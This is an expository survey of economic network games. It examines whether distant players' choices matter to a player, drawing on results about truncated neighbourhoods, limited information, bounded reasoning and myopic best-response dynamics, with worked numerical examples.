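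*A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (2020) compares sparse networks with complete ones, in which every player is linked to every other. As a complete network grows, any two players become nearly independent because each is a tiny part of the average the other responds to. In a sparse network, a player's immediate neighbours continue to matter however large the network gets, and two players become nearly independent only if they are far apart.

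### A ring of known actions

Truncation leaves an error because the player has to guess what happens outside the ball. Neuman and Tuschmann show that the error disappears if the player knows the equilibrium actions of everyone in the ball who has links outside it. The player can then hold those actions fixed, solve for everyone else in the ball, and get exactly the same actions as in the full equilibrium.

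For example, suppose player 1 on the five-player line knows that player 3's equilibrium action is 1.92. With bᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.25, only two equations remain:

- a₁ = 1 + 0.25a₂
- a₂ = 1 + 0.25(a₁ + 1.92)

Their solution is a₁ = 1.46 and a₂ = 1.85, as before. Player 1 would get the same answer even if it were wrong about the payoffs of players 4 and 5 or did not know those players existed. Everything beyond the ring affects player 1 only through the actions on the ring, so once player 1 knows those actions, it needs no other information about the outside.

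The smallest ring is a player's own neighbours, and for this ring the result is the familiar one that a player who sees its neighbours' actions can ignore the rest of the graph. Wider rings are useful when a player can observe a few prominent people at some distance but not those in between. Estimates of the ring's actions are also useful. Under the contraction condition, if the player's estimate of each action on a ring k links away is off by at most ε, its own action will be off by at most ρᵏε.

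But knowing the ring's actions is a strong requirement. In a game that everyone plays once and simultaneously, players have nothing to observe before choosing. In a game that unfolds over time, the actions that Neuman and Tuschmann hold fixed are complete plans, including how the players on the ring will respond to future random events. Nobody can learn these plans by watching what those players do today. The method also assumes equilibrium. If player 1 were considering a commitment to work much harder, player 3 would respond to it, and 1.92 would no longer be the right number to use.

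### Players who plan ahead

*On the Unimportance of Distant Players in Sparse Stochastic Differential Network Games* (Cirant and Redaelli, 2026) shows that distant players need not become more important when people look further into the future, even though their influence has more time to arrive.

In Cirant and Redaelli's games, each player steers a position, such as a firm's production capacity, that also drifts at random. Steering and being in a bad position relative to its neighbours both lower the player's payoff. Players choose plans for the whole period up to some final date T, so their foresight horizon is as long as the game. Cirant and Redaelli then pick one player, keep everyone within r links, and let the players at the edge follow any paths that don't swing too widely. If interactions are weak enough and r is large enough, the chosen player's optimal path barely changes. The required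 r depends on the acceptable error, but not on T or the total number of players.

They need several conditions:

- Each player's costs depend only on its own position and its neighbours' positions, and no player affects more than a fixed number of others.
- Steering costs are convex, so that each further increase in effort costs at least as much as the last, with enough curvature to rule out violent changes of course.
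- The cost of a position is strongly convex in the player's own position. This means that each player has a single best position, given what the others do, and is pulled back towards it more strongly the further away it is.
- Neighbours' effects are weak compared with this pull. For the result to hold over every horizon, the pull has to be stronger than a neighbour's effect by a factor at least as large as the number of players that anyone affects.
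- The number of players at distance r grows no faster than some fixed number to the power of r, and the equations that describe the equilibrium have a smooth solution.

The length of the horizon doesn't matter because each player is pulled towards their own best position. In a long game, a distant disturbance has time to spread, but every player along the way resists being moved and passes on only part of it. This resistance can fail if the position costs are not convex. Cirant and Redaelli say that their estimates then depend on the horizon T, so distant players can matter more in longer games.

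In one example, players stand in a large circle and each wants to be near μ times the position of each neighbour, where μ is between 0 and 1. If the penalty for being away from that target is quadratic, any μ below 1 is enough to make a distant player's choice matter too little to react to. For penalties whose curvature varies, μ times the greatest curvature has to stay below the smallest.

Players in the main theorem commit to plans that depend on random events but don't respond if someone else departs from equilibrium. They anticipate how the game will develop but don't try to influence others by moving first. Cirant and Redaelli report that their earlier work found that influence fades similarly with distance in chains of players whose strategies do respond to everyone's current position, so the result probably doesn't depend on players committing to plans. They also point out that the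 theorem can be true without being informative. If the network is small or the acceptable error is tiny, the required radius may include every player.

### When neighbours affect each other strongly

All these results apply only when interaction is weak, and they stop applying at different strengths. *A variational inequality framework for network games*, by Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), compares several conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium. One limits λ times the largest number of neighbours, which in the effort game is the same as requiring ρ to be below 1. Another limits λ times the largest eigenvalue of the network, which is less strict when links run both ways. On the five-player line, the first condition requires λ to be below 0.5, while the second requires it to be below 0.58.

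Between these two values there is still exactly one equilibrium, but a distant player can have a large effect. At λ = 0.55, a one-unit rise in b₅ raises player 1's action by 1.42 units, so the effect after four links is larger than the original change. If player 1 had to choose without seeing player 2, ignoring this effect would be a serious mistake.

Relying on a model of the game is also dangerous when players interact strongly. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) study players who each calculate an equilibrium from their own beliefs and then commit to their part of it. They measure the gap between the cost a player expected and the cost it ends up with, and prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large even when players' beliefs are almost identical. This holds whether the players disagree about standalone terms or link strengths.

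The first proof uses three players in a circle, each influenced by one other with strength γ. Each player believes that its own standalone term is slightly below 1 and that the other two players' terms are exactly 1. With an own term of 0.99, the gap is 0.009 at γ = 0.5, 0.06 at γ = 0.9 and 0.66 at γ = 0.99, and goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

Payoffs go to infinity even faster than the gap, so as a share of the payoff that each player expected, the gap falls from about 0.4% at γ = 0.5 to about 0.01% at γ = 0.99. Errors do more harm when the true standalone terms nearly cancel because some players have reasons to do more and others to do less. Equilibrium actions are then modest, but at γ = 0.99 the same error of 0.01 in all three terms moves every calculated action by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 unit.

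It is also hard to tell which distant player deserves attention. In a ten-player example, Ferguson and colleagues give player 4 a wrong belief about one other player's standalone term. Player 4 loses 3.78 if the mistake concerns player 3, but only 3.11 if it concerns player 5, although player 5 has the highest centrality in the network, measured by the same sum over walks that gives equilibrium effort. The loss depends on how much the distant player influences the people player 4 is responding to, and a centrality ranking doesn't show this.

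*A Phase Transition in Large Network Games* (Shende, Vasal and Vishwanath, 2021) seems to offer a more reassuring result, that changes to a network have no effect on equilibrium below a threshold. The model starts with a large network whose links have random strengths and adds a pattern of extra links with overall strength θ. The size of the random variation is measured by σ. If θ is below σ, the equilibrium has no detectable resemblance to the added pattern as the network grows. Above σ, the squared overlap between the equilibrium and the pattern is 1 − σ²/θ², so it is 0.75 when θ is twice σ. Simulations with 2,000 players match the formula closely.

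This threshold doesn't apply to the ordinary effort game. Shende and colleagues set every standalone term to zero and choose the cost of effort so that the game is exactly at its critical value. The equilibrium is then the network's leading eigenvector, the pattern of actions that reproduces itself when everyone responds to it, and it can have any scale. They also require all links to be positive so that actions can't be negative, but the link strengths in their first model are random and centred on zero, which makes about half of them negative. And they change a pattern of links across the entire network, whereas the question here is about one distant player's choice. Below the critical value, the effect on player 1 has no threshold and is proportional to the change in b₅, however small.

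### Hubs, short paths and small effects that add up

The fading of influence with distance helps a player only if most other players are far away. On a line, a radius of 8 includes 16 other people. If everyone had 20 contacts, the average in the Karnataka survey, and no contacts overlapped, a player would have 380 people two links away, 7,220 three links away and 2.6 million five links away. Real contacts overlap a great deal, but a radius of 8 will still cover the whole of many social networks. In those networks the truncated game is the full game, so Neuman and Tuschmann's theorem, though correct, saves the player no work.

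Hubs shorten distances even more. In a star, any two players are at most two links apart, however many players there are. A hub can also break Cirant and Redaelli's requirement that nobody affects more than a fixed number of others. They give a related example with one-way links on a grid, where redirecting a few links lets players who are far from the centre by one route respond directly to players next to the centre. This tightens the limit on interaction strength.

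Firms seem to be connected in this way. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) reports that even the largest firms trade with only a small portion of all firms but can reach most of the others through two or three links. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, gives the example of the Great East Japan Earthquake, which at first mainly hit electricity generation but quickly and substantially affected other sectors. This shows that a shock three links away can still matter when the links are important, but it is not evidence about strategic foresight, because a missing delivery stops a production line whether or not anyone reasons about it.

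Many small effects can also add up to a large one. Consider an endless tree in which everyone has 20 neighbours, with λ = 0.025, so that ρ is 0.5 as in the first line example. If the standalone term of one player four links away rises by 1, your equilibrium action rises by about 0.0000004, which is too little to react to. But if the term rises by 1 for everyone four or more links away, your action rises by 0.11. At λ = 0.045, where ρ is 0.9, it rises by 6.3. Raising the term for the whole tree, including you, would raise your action by 10 at this higher λ, so 63% of the effect comes from people at least four links away, each of whom has a negligible effect alone.

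Distant changes therefore matter more when they happen together. If the standalone terms of those distant players each moved up or down by 1 at random, independently of each other, the changes would mostly cancel. At ρ = 0.5, they would typically move your action by only about 0.00015. A recession or a new technology moves many players' terms in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel in this way. It is thus much safer to ignore one stranger's decision than the state of the economy, even in the same network with the same payoffs. How far small shocks cancel also depends on the network's shape. *Networks, Shocks, and Systemic Risk* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) uses a single framework for network games, production and finance to rank networks by their overall performance when shocks are small.

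### Choices that jump

The contraction condition assumes that people can make small adjustments. Someone deciding whether to buy a product can't, so a small change among their neighbours may have no effect or may switch them from no to yes. Suppose each player on a long line buys if at least one neighbour has bought. A single committed buyer at one end can then set off purchases all the way to the other end, and the last person responds just as strongly as the first. If everyone instead needs both neighbours to buy first, the same buyer has no effect even one link away. How far a purchase spreads depends on people's thresholds and starting choices, so distance alone doesn't predict it well.

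Something similar can happen when actions are continuous but institutions can fail. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that dense links between banks make the system more stable as long as shocks are small, because many banks share each loss. Once shocks pass a certain size, the same links spread the damage. A bank that has been unaffected by distant banks' troubles through years of small losses therefore can't infer that it would be unaffected by a large one.

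## What do players choose when they know only their own neighbourhood or reason only a few steps?

Suppose everyone in a network chooses once, at the same time. Players can't react to their neighbours' choices, so a distant change affects a player's choice only if the player knows about it and works out what it implies. If players with only local information behave differently from the fully informed players of standard theory, the difference should appear in this setting.

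### Knowing only your number of links

Galeotti and colleagues study players who know how many neighbours they have but not who those neighbours are. They know only how likely each neighbour is to have one link, two links and so on. A student planning a career in diplomacy is in this position when she decides how many languages to learn.

In the best-shot game, a player can buy a book or borrow a neighbour's copy. Access to a copy is worth 1, and buying one costs c, where c is less than 1. On a star with a hub and five outer players, the total payoff is 6 − c in the full-information equilibrium where only the hub buys, and 6 − 5c in the one where only the outer players buy.

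Now suppose this star is a small part of a large population with five people who have one link for every person who has five. Each kind of person then has half of all link ends, so a neighbour is equally likely to be of either kind. Suppose also that you can't infer anything about your neighbours' numbers of links from your own, and let c be 25/64, or about 0.39.

Buying gives a sure payoff of 1 − c, or 0.61. Not buying gives a payoff of 1 if at least one neighbour buys. If each neighbour buys with probability p, a player with k links expects 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ from not buying. This rises with k, so if a player with k links prefers not to buy, everyone with more links does too. In any equilibrium where players with the same number of links behave alike, those with fewer links than some cutoff therefore buy and those with more don't.

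In this population, people with one link buy and people with five don't, so p is 1/2. Someone with one link would expect only 0.5 from not buying, less than the 0.61 from buying, while someone with five links expects 0.97 from not buying. This is the only equilibrium of this kind. If the people with five links bought as well, everybody would be sure of finding a copy to borrow and nobody would want to buy.

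So on the star, the outer players buy and the hub borrows. The other equilibrium disappears because it requires each outer player to know that its one neighbour is a hub that will buy. An outer player who knows only its own number of links can't tell a hub from another player with one link.

### Why less information can sharpen a prediction

Under full information, a player's plan can depend on any detail of the network, and many combinations of plans can be equilibria. A player who knows only its number of links needs to plan just one choice for each possible number, which leaves far fewer combinations that could be equilibria.

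In an example by Galeotti and colleagues, everyone has one or two links, and each player wants to act only if a neighbour acts. If players know only their own number of links, and neighbours' numbers are independent, people with two links are always at least as active as people with one. If players also know how many links their neighbours have, people with one link can be more active than people with two, because there is an equilibrium in which two people linked only to each other both act and everyone else does nothing.

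Less information also makes it easier to say what happens when people gain links. Suppose there are two separate stars, each with five outer players and a hub that buys. Under full information, a new link between one hub and an outer player of the other star can leave everyone's choice unchanged. If the new link joins the two hubs, they can't both go on buying, and the best remaining equilibrium has six buyers instead of two. Galeotti and colleagues get a general answer when players know only numbers of links. In their example, which also has c = 25/64, neighbours at first have one or two links with equal probability, and people with two links never buy. When neighbours have two or three links instead, people with two links buy with probability 3/4. Yet the chance that a neighbour buys falls from 1/2 to 3/8, because more neighbours are now well connected and expect to borrow.

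A sharper prediction may describe a worse outcome. On the star, the predicted equilibrium has five books instead of one, and the total payoff is 4.05 instead of 5.61. Elsewhere in the population, one in 32 of the people with five links has only five-link neighbours, and so has no access to a book. This can't happen in a full-information equilibrium, because anyone without access to a copy would buy one.

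Limited information can reduce the number of equilibria, but games with complements can still have several, often including one in which nobody acts. If people link only to others with the same number of links, they can infer their neighbours' number from their own, and in some of these games almost any pattern of behaviour can then be an equilibrium. Economists have also objected to similar results in other games, because the equilibrium that remains can depend on exactly what the players don't know. Galeotti and colleagues reply that for networks there is a natural assumption to make, since people often have a fair idea of how many contacts they will have but not who those contacts will be. That seems right for a student choosing languages, but less so for an office worker, who knows her colleagues by name.

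### Expected walks

In the model by Chaudhuri and colleagues (Matthew Jackson is a co-author of the 2024 version), players know exactly who their neighbours are. They also share a prior, which assigns a probability to every network that could have formed. Each player rules out the networks that don't match its own links, updates the probabilities of the rest and chooses the effort with the highest expected payoff.

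The 2023 version by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives an example with three players. Player 2 is linked to player 1 but not to player 3. This leaves player 2 with two possible graphs, one in which players 1 and 3 are linked and one in which they aren't. If all eight graphs on three players were equally likely beforehand, each of these two now has a probability of 1/2.

Suppose the players play the effort game with bᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.25. In equilibrium, every player with one link chooses 1.4 and every player with two links chooses 1.8. Player 2 thinks player 1 is equally likely to have one link or two, so it expects player 1 to choose 1.6. Its best response is therefore 1 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.4.

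Under full information, player 2 would choose 1.33 in one graph and 1.43 in the other, an average of 1.38. The Bayesian choice of 1.40 is slightly higher. To see why, count the walks of length three that start at player 2:

- 2-1-2-1 certainly exists, so it counts as 1.
- 2-1-3-1 exists only if players 1 and 3 are linked, so it counts as 1/2.
- 2-1-2-3 also counts as 1/2, although player 2 knows that it doesn't exist.
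- 2-1-3-2 counts as 1/4, although player 2 knows that it doesn't exist either.

The total is 2.25, while the two graphs contain an average of 1.5 such walks. The last two walks use the missing link between players 2 and 3. Player 1 can't see that this link is missing and works somewhat harder in case it exists. Player 2 responds to player 1's effort, so player 2 has to count walks that don't exist but that player 1 thinks might. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that equilibrium effort is always a sum of expected walks in this sense, and that it generally differs from the average of the full-information efforts.

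Players can also learn something about the rest of the network from their own links. Suppose links form at random in a large population, and the average number of links per person is equally likely to be two or six. Someone with two links should put the probability of the denser network at 14% and expect each neighbour to have about 3.6 links. Someone with six links should put it at 93% and expect each neighbour to have about 6.7. People with many links therefore work harder both because they have more neighbours and because they expect more from each one. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that this kind of uncertainty widens the gap in effort between poorly and well-connected people.

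### Knowing the map when others don't

The full-information solution may be useless even to a player who knows the whole network. Chaudhuri and colleagues show this with networks that have a core of players linked to everyone and a periphery of players linked only to the core. Before players see their links, all such networks are equally likely. A peripheral player can work out the network because its neighbours are exactly the core, but a core player is linked to everyone and can't tell which of its neighbours are also in the core.

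With seven players, λ = 0.1 and a core of two, full-information effort is 1.88 in the core and 1.38 in the periphery. When players know only their own links, the two core players overestimate the size of the core and choose 2.16. The peripheral players know that the core has only two members, but they also know that the core players don't know this, so their best choice is 1.43 rather than 1.38.

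This makes it harder to decide whom to inform. Suppose a manager who wants to maximise total effort can show one player the whole network, and everyone knows which player this is. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that, under a prior in which every possible network is equally likely, the best choice can be a player with no links. An uninformed neighbour assumes that you have about n/2 links, where n is the number of players. If you have fewer, a neighbour who knows your true number will work less hard with you than an uninformed one would, and you reduce your own effort in response.

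However, this result relies on the odd prior that every network is equally likely. People in a town of 10,000 would then expect each neighbour to know about 5,000 others. Almost everybody has fewer links than that, so the informed player brings bad news. With a more realistic prior, the manager might well do better to inform somebody with links.

### When the news stops part of the way

The same approach shows how a change in player 5's payoff affects player 1 on the five-player line. Suppose everyone knows the line and the original payoffs, and then b₅ rises by 1. Some players hear about the rise and know who else has heard, while the others don't suspect any change. With λ = 0.25, efforts change as follows.

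| Who has heard | Player 5 | Player 4 | Player 3 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 5 only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 4 and 5 | 1.067 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 3, 4 and 5 | 1.071 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1.072 | 0.287 | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

In a game that everyone plays only once, local players therefore don't react to distant changes. At this value of λ, their not reacting makes almost no difference. At λ = 0.45 it matters more, even for players who know about the change. If only players 4 and 5 know, player 4 raises its effort by 0.56, compared with 0.86 under full information, because it can't expect player 3 to raise its effort too.

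### Biased estimates and poorly chosen targets

Economists often use data on people's links and actions to estimate λ, which measures the strength of peer effects. They then use the estimate to decide whom a programme should target. Breza and colleagues argue that both the estimate and the choice of targets can be wrong if researchers assume that players have full information when they don't.

In their model, the strength of each link is random and independent of all the others, and players see only the strengths of their own links. Equilibrium efforts are

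a = b + λG(I − λE[G])⁻¹b

where G is the actual table of link strengths and E[G] is the table of their expected values. Each player uses its actual links for the first step of every walk and the expected network for the rest.

Breza and colleagues prove that average effort is lower with local knowledge than with full information. The difference comes from walks that use the same link more than once. If a link exists half the time, a walk that uses it twice also exists half the time, but players who can't see the link multiply 1/2 by 1/2 and count the walk as 1/4. The difference can be small. In the three-player game above, which doesn't quite fit their assumptions, average effort across all players and all eight graphs is 1.400 with local knowledge and 1.405 with full information.

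Errors in estimates can be larger. Suppose a researcher observes the three-player network in which player 1 is linked to both others. Player 1 chooses 1.8 and the others choose 1.4. The researcher correctly assumes that bᵢ = 1 but wrongly assumes that everyone knew the network. The researcher would calculate λ as 0.8/2.8, or 0.29, from player 1's choice and as 0.4/1.8, or 0.22, from player 2's. The true value is 0.25. Both estimates are wrong because the players were responding to the effort of 1.6 that they expected from each neighbour, not to the effort their neighbours actually made.

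To see how information affects targeting, suppose a subsidy raises one player's b by 1 on the five-player line. With full information and λ = 0.25, total effort rises by 1.92 if player 3 gets the subsidy and by 1.46 if player 1 does. If only the recipient knows about the subsidy and everyone chooses once, total effort rises by exactly 1 in both cases, so centrality doesn't help in choosing the recipient. Announcing the subsidy would then raise total effort more than choosing the best recipient would. Breza and colleagues argue from theory and don't estimate how large such errors are in real data, so it's hard to say how many published estimates are seriously wrong.

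### Is a shared prior any more realistic?

An obvious objection to these models is that they require players to know more, not less. To know the network of a village with 196 households, the average size in the Karnataka survey, a player must know which of the 19,110 pairs of households are linked. A prior over all possible networks in that village assigns a probability to each of 2¹⁹¹¹⁰ networks, a number with more than 5,700 digits. Everybody must also have the same prior and know that the others have it. Villagers who can't say whether two acquaintances lend each other money surely don't have such a prior.

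In its literal form the objection is correct, but players may not need the list. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that if the prior treats everybody alike and people's numbers of links are independent, the effort of a player with d links is

a(d) = 1 + λd/(1 − λD)

where D is the number of links that players expect a neighbour to have. The fraction 1/(1 − λD) is the effort they expect from each neighbour. A player who has learned this one number from experience can multiply it by λd, add 1 and forget about the prior.

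A short description of the network can be enough even when it treats people differently. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, describe a network by the random process that generates it. In a school with two groups of pupils, for example, the process might link two pupils with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.1 if they are not. Parise and Ozdaglar calculate the equilibrium of an idealised game with infinitely many players and show that it is nearly an equilibrium for players who know the process but not the network it produced. Each pupil would need to know the sizes of the two groups and the two probabilities.

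On the five-player line, efforts change little when players know the shape of the network and how many links they have, but can't tell which of the three middle positions they occupy. With λ = 0.25, the two end players choose 1.47 and the three middle players choose 1.87. Under full information, the end players choose 1.46, players 2 and 4 choose 1.85, and player 3 chooses 1.92. At λ = 0.45, player 3 has the largest error, with an effort about 8% too low.

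An inaccurate summary of the network is a bigger problem than a short one. Villagers in Karnataka perceived a network at least 38% denser than the real one. Suppose everyone has 20 links but believes their neighbours have 27.6, or 38% more. At λ = 0.025, this belief raises effort from 2.0 to 2.6. At λ = 0.035, it raises effort from 3.3 to 21.6, because the supposed network is almost dense enough for efforts to grow without limit. When interaction is strong, players therefore need an accurate idea of the average number of links, even if they don't need to know the whole network.

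### A limited number of steps

These players reason without limit, even though they may know little about the network. To calculate the expected walks of length three, player 2 had to think about what player 1 thinks about player 2's links. To isolate the effect of limited reasoning, we now assume that everyone knows the whole network again but reasons only a few steps.

The calculation needs a starting guess. Suppose that a player who reasons one step assumes that everyone else will choose zero, and best-responds to that. A player who reasons two steps assumes that everyone else reasons one step, and so on. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of efforts when everybody reasons k steps, then a⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and each further step applies the best-response equation once:

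- a⁽¹⁾ = b
- a⁽²⁾ = b + λGa⁽¹⁾ = b + λGb
- a⁽³⁾ = b + λGa⁽²⁾ = b + λGb + λ²G²b

After k steps, the player has added up the first k terms of the walk sum, which cover walks of up to k − 1 links, and has ignored all longer ones. Player 3 on the line, with bᵢ = 1, would choose:

| Steps | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.45 | λ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
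| 4 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 0.66 |
| Equilibrium | 1.92 | 5.36 | 0.69 |

With complements, people who stop reasoning early choose too little effort. Three steps bring effort to 91% of its equilibrium level at λ = 0.25 but only 51% at λ = 0.45. With substitutes, effort alternates between too high and too low with each additional step. Taking three steps means reasoning two steps beyond one's own payoffs, which fewer than half of the subjects in Kneeland's ring games managed.

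These numbers depend on the starting guess. If players start from a list of efforts s instead of zero, a⁽ᵏ⁾ has the extra term λᵏGᵏs. Zero is a pessimistic guess in a game with complements, and people who have worked together before would probably start from what their colleagues usually do. If that is the equilibrium, they will choose their equilibrium effort after one step.

A good starting guess doesn't help players react to distant news, though. Suppose everyone is at the equilibrium for λ = 0.45, hears that b₅ has risen by 1, and reasons three steps from the old efforts. Player 5 then raises its effort by 1.20, player 4 by 0.45 and player 3 by 0.20, while players 1 and 2 don't change theirs. With unlimited reasoning, all five would raise their effort by more, player 3 by 0.52 and player 1 by 0.13. So people can choose about the right effort in normal times and still underreact to a change,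 even if they know exactly what changed.

Reasoning only a few steps also has a different effect from knowing only one's neighbourhood. If player 3 knows only about its two neighbours, treats everyone else as choosing zero and solves this smaller game completely, it chooses 3.19 at λ = 0.45. If it knows the whole line but reasons only two steps, it chooses 1.90. In both cases it ignores everyone more than one link away, but in the first it accounts for all the repeated feedback between itself and its neighbours. When neighbours affect each other strongly, much of the shortfall from reasoning only a few steps comes from neglecting this local feedback.

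### A rule of thumb for what neighbours will do

Canen and colleagues build an empirical model of players with local information and bounded foresight. A player's payoff depends on the average action of its neighbours, and each player has some traits that its neighbours can see and others that are private. Players know the network only around themselves, so they can't work out what their neighbours know about players further away. Instead, they assume that their neighbours see things as they do, which Canen and colleagues call "belief projection". For example, if player i considers j more important than k, it believes that each of its neighbours does too.

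The rule gives an explicit formula for each player's choice. Players respond more to someone who affects a large share of their neighbours. They also respond more to their own circumstances when interactions are strong, because they expect their neighbours to notice those circumstances and react. If the network consists of separate groups whose members are all linked to one another, the formula matches the equilibrium exactly.

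Under belief projection, each person's action depends only on people nearby, so researchers, who seldom have data on a whole network, can work with a sample of neighbourhoods. In equilibrium, each action depends on everyone the person is connected to, however indirectly, so missing data on distant people can spoil the analysis. Canen and colleagues use the model to study how municipalities decide on the presence of the state in their area.

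Canen and colleagues say the rule doesn't seem unrealistic when people's importance comes from things like skills or assets, on which most observers would agree. The rule is less convincing when importance comes from position. On the line, player 1 matters a great deal to player 2 but much less to player 3, and player 2 would be wrong to assume otherwise.

### When more awareness means less investment

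Learning more about the network or thinking further ahead does not always benefit every player. Computer security is one example, because a firm that protects itself also makes attacks on its partners less likely. Suppose that five firms form a line and that each firm's protection z is its own investment plus a quarter of its neighbours' total investment. Each firm's payoff is 2z − ½z² minus its own investment, so its best response is to bring z up to exactly 1 by investing 1 minus a quarter of its neighbours' total investment.

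At first, no firm realises that its neighbours' spending protects it, so each invests 1. When firm 3 finds out, it cuts its investment to 0.5, and its payoff rises from 0.875 to 1. Its two neighbours lose 0.07 each because firm 3 now protects them less, so together they lose slightly more than firm 3 gains.

If all five firms understand the whole network and play the equilibrium, total investment falls from 5 to 3.62. Firms 2 and 4 do slightly better than when no firm understands the network, the other three do worse, and the total payoff drops from 4.06 to 3.88. Each firm still benefits from its own understanding, given what the others do.

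Awareness can also raise investment. If the firms reason two steps, each expects its neighbours to invest 1, and total investment is 3. If they reason three steps, they realise that their neighbours are cutting back too, and the total rises to 3.88. A regulator who wants more investment would therefore need to know how many steps the firms already reason before deciding whether to tell them more.

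## Do players who watch only their neighbours and update myopically reach the full-information equilibrium?

People in networks usually choose more than once, so a worker can respond to what her colleagues did last month instead of predicting what they will do. The simplest way to do this is myopic updating, which means choosing what is best now against the actions last seen, without considering how others will react. Players who see only their neighbours and update this way often reach the full-information equilibrium, but it can take a long time, and in some games they never reach it.

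### A change that moves one link per round

Suppose the five workers on the line are in equilibrium when b₅ rises permanently by 1. In each round, all five respond simultaneously to the efforts they saw in the previous round. In round one, only player 5 reacts, raising its effort by 1. Player 4 sees this and raises its effort by λ in round two. Player 3 then raises its effort by λ² in round three, player 2 by λ³ in round four, and player 1 by λ⁴ in round five.

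This is the contribution of the direct walk between players 5 and 1. Walks that double back take longer, so the four walks of length 6 add 4λ⁶ in round seven, and the thirteen walks of length 8 add 13λ⁸ in round nine. Eventually player 1's effort includes the whole sum over walks, which is the full-information value.

The table gives the rise in player 1's effort, with its share of the full-information value in brackets.

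| Round | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0039 (76%) | 0.041 (31%) |
| 7 | 0.0049 (95%) | 0.074 (57%) |
| 9 | 0.0051 (99%) | 0.096 (73%) |
| 13 | 0.0051 (100%) | 0.118 (90%) |
| 23 | 0.0051 (100%) | 0.130 (99%) |
| Full information | 0.0051 | 0.131 |

So the full-information model correctly predicts where the workers end up, but not how or when they get there. A researcher measuring player 1's response would find none in round four and, at λ = 0.45, less than a third of the eventual effect in round five. From the round-five result, the researcher might wrongly conclude that distant players hardly matter.

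After k rounds, the workers' efforts are exactly what they would have chosen immediately if they had all heard the news and reasoned k steps from their old efforts.

The delay matters more if the change is temporary. Suppose b₅ rises for one round only, and λ = 0.45. Fully informed workers would all respond in that round, player 1 by 0.131. If workers are myopic, the effect spreads only from neighbour to neighbour, one step per round. Player 1's effort stays the same for four rounds, then is above its original level by 0.041 in round five, 0.033 in round seven, 0.022 in round nine and so on. These increases add up to 0.131, but they all come after b₅ has returned to its original level. If circumstances change faster than information spreads, distant players will always be responding to out-of-date conditions.

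### Players who overshoot together

Myopic updating can fail to reach equilibrium when players want to offset each other's actions. Suppose two neighbouring flats each get a share δ of the other's heating. Each resident wants a total warmth of 1, so they set their own heating to 1 minus δ times their neighbour's. If δ = 1, both start at 0 and both adjust at the same time, they turn their heating up to 1, find it too hot, turn it down to 0, and repeat this forever. If they take turns, the first resident chooses 1, the second then needs no heating, and neither changes their setting again.

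With δ = 0.9, the two residents settle even if they always adjust at the same time. Their settings go 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18 and so on towards 0.53, with each swing 10% smaller than the last.

Players can swing endlessly even when the equilibrium is unique. Take three flats that all warm each other, with δ = 0.6. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.45. But if all three start at 0 and update simultaneously, they all choose 1. Each then gets 1.2 from the other two, so they all return to 0 and the cycle repeats. If they take turns, they converge to 0.45. In a group of 100 people who all affect each other, the equilibrium is unique for any δ below 1, but simultaneous updating is only sure to settle if δ is below 1/99.

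Players who want to match each other can also fail to reach equilibrium. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) give the example of two players who each want to choose the other's colour. If one starts with black and the other with white, and both revise at every step, they swap colours forever.

It helps if players don't revise in every round. If the two players each revise in half of all rounds, there is a 50% chance in any round that exactly one of them moves, which settles the game. If they each revise in 99% of rounds, the chance is only about 2%, and they need about 50 rounds on average. For larger networks, Penna and Viennot prove that this kind of matching game settles reasonably quickly if each player revises independently with a probability somewhat below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any player has. If that number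 is 20, this means each player revises in fewer than one round in 20. Penna and Viennot also show that in some networks, if players revise much more often than this, the time to settle will almost certainly grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Real people seldom all reconsider at the same moment, so perpetual swings are probably rare outside settings with a common timetable, such as annual budgets. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) supports this view. It shows that when players respond only to what they can observe, for example by best-responding but sometimes keeping their old action, they reach a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in all but a vanishingly small fraction of large games that have one. However, this fraction is calculated over all possible games, and the games people play on networks are not a random sample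 of them.

### How long it takes to settle

*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) measures how long players take to settle in games like the heating example. At each step, one randomly chosen player best-responds. A round has as many steps as there are players, so each player moves once per round on average.

On random networks, play settled quickly whenever δ was low enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. It slowed sharply near values of δ at which an equilibrium stops being stable. With two players, each effective move multiplies the distance from equilibrium by δ, so shrinking that distance to a thousandth of its starting value takes about 66 rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 690 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, play reaches equilibrium in a single move, because any pair of settings that adds up to 1 is then an equilibrium.

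Some players can also seem to have settled when they haven't. With five flats in a row and δ = 0.99, the only equilibrium has flats 1, 3 and 5 heating fully and flats 2 and 4 not heating at all. Suppose everyone starts at 0, and flats 2 and 4 move first. Both choose 1, and flat 3, with a warm neighbour on each side, leaves its heating off. Flats 1 and 2 then slowly shift towards an even split of about 0.5 each, and so do flats 4 and 5. Flat 3 keeps its heating off for roughly 500 rounds, until its neighbours have cut back enough to leave it slightly too cold. It then turns on its heating, its neighbours cut back further, and all five move to the equilibrium.

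Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. In 10,000 simulated runs on the five-player line, about 21% were slow in this way. They warn that a researcher running a simulation with a loose stopping rule would mistake the temporary pattern for an equilibrium. An economist watching real people could easily make the same mistake.

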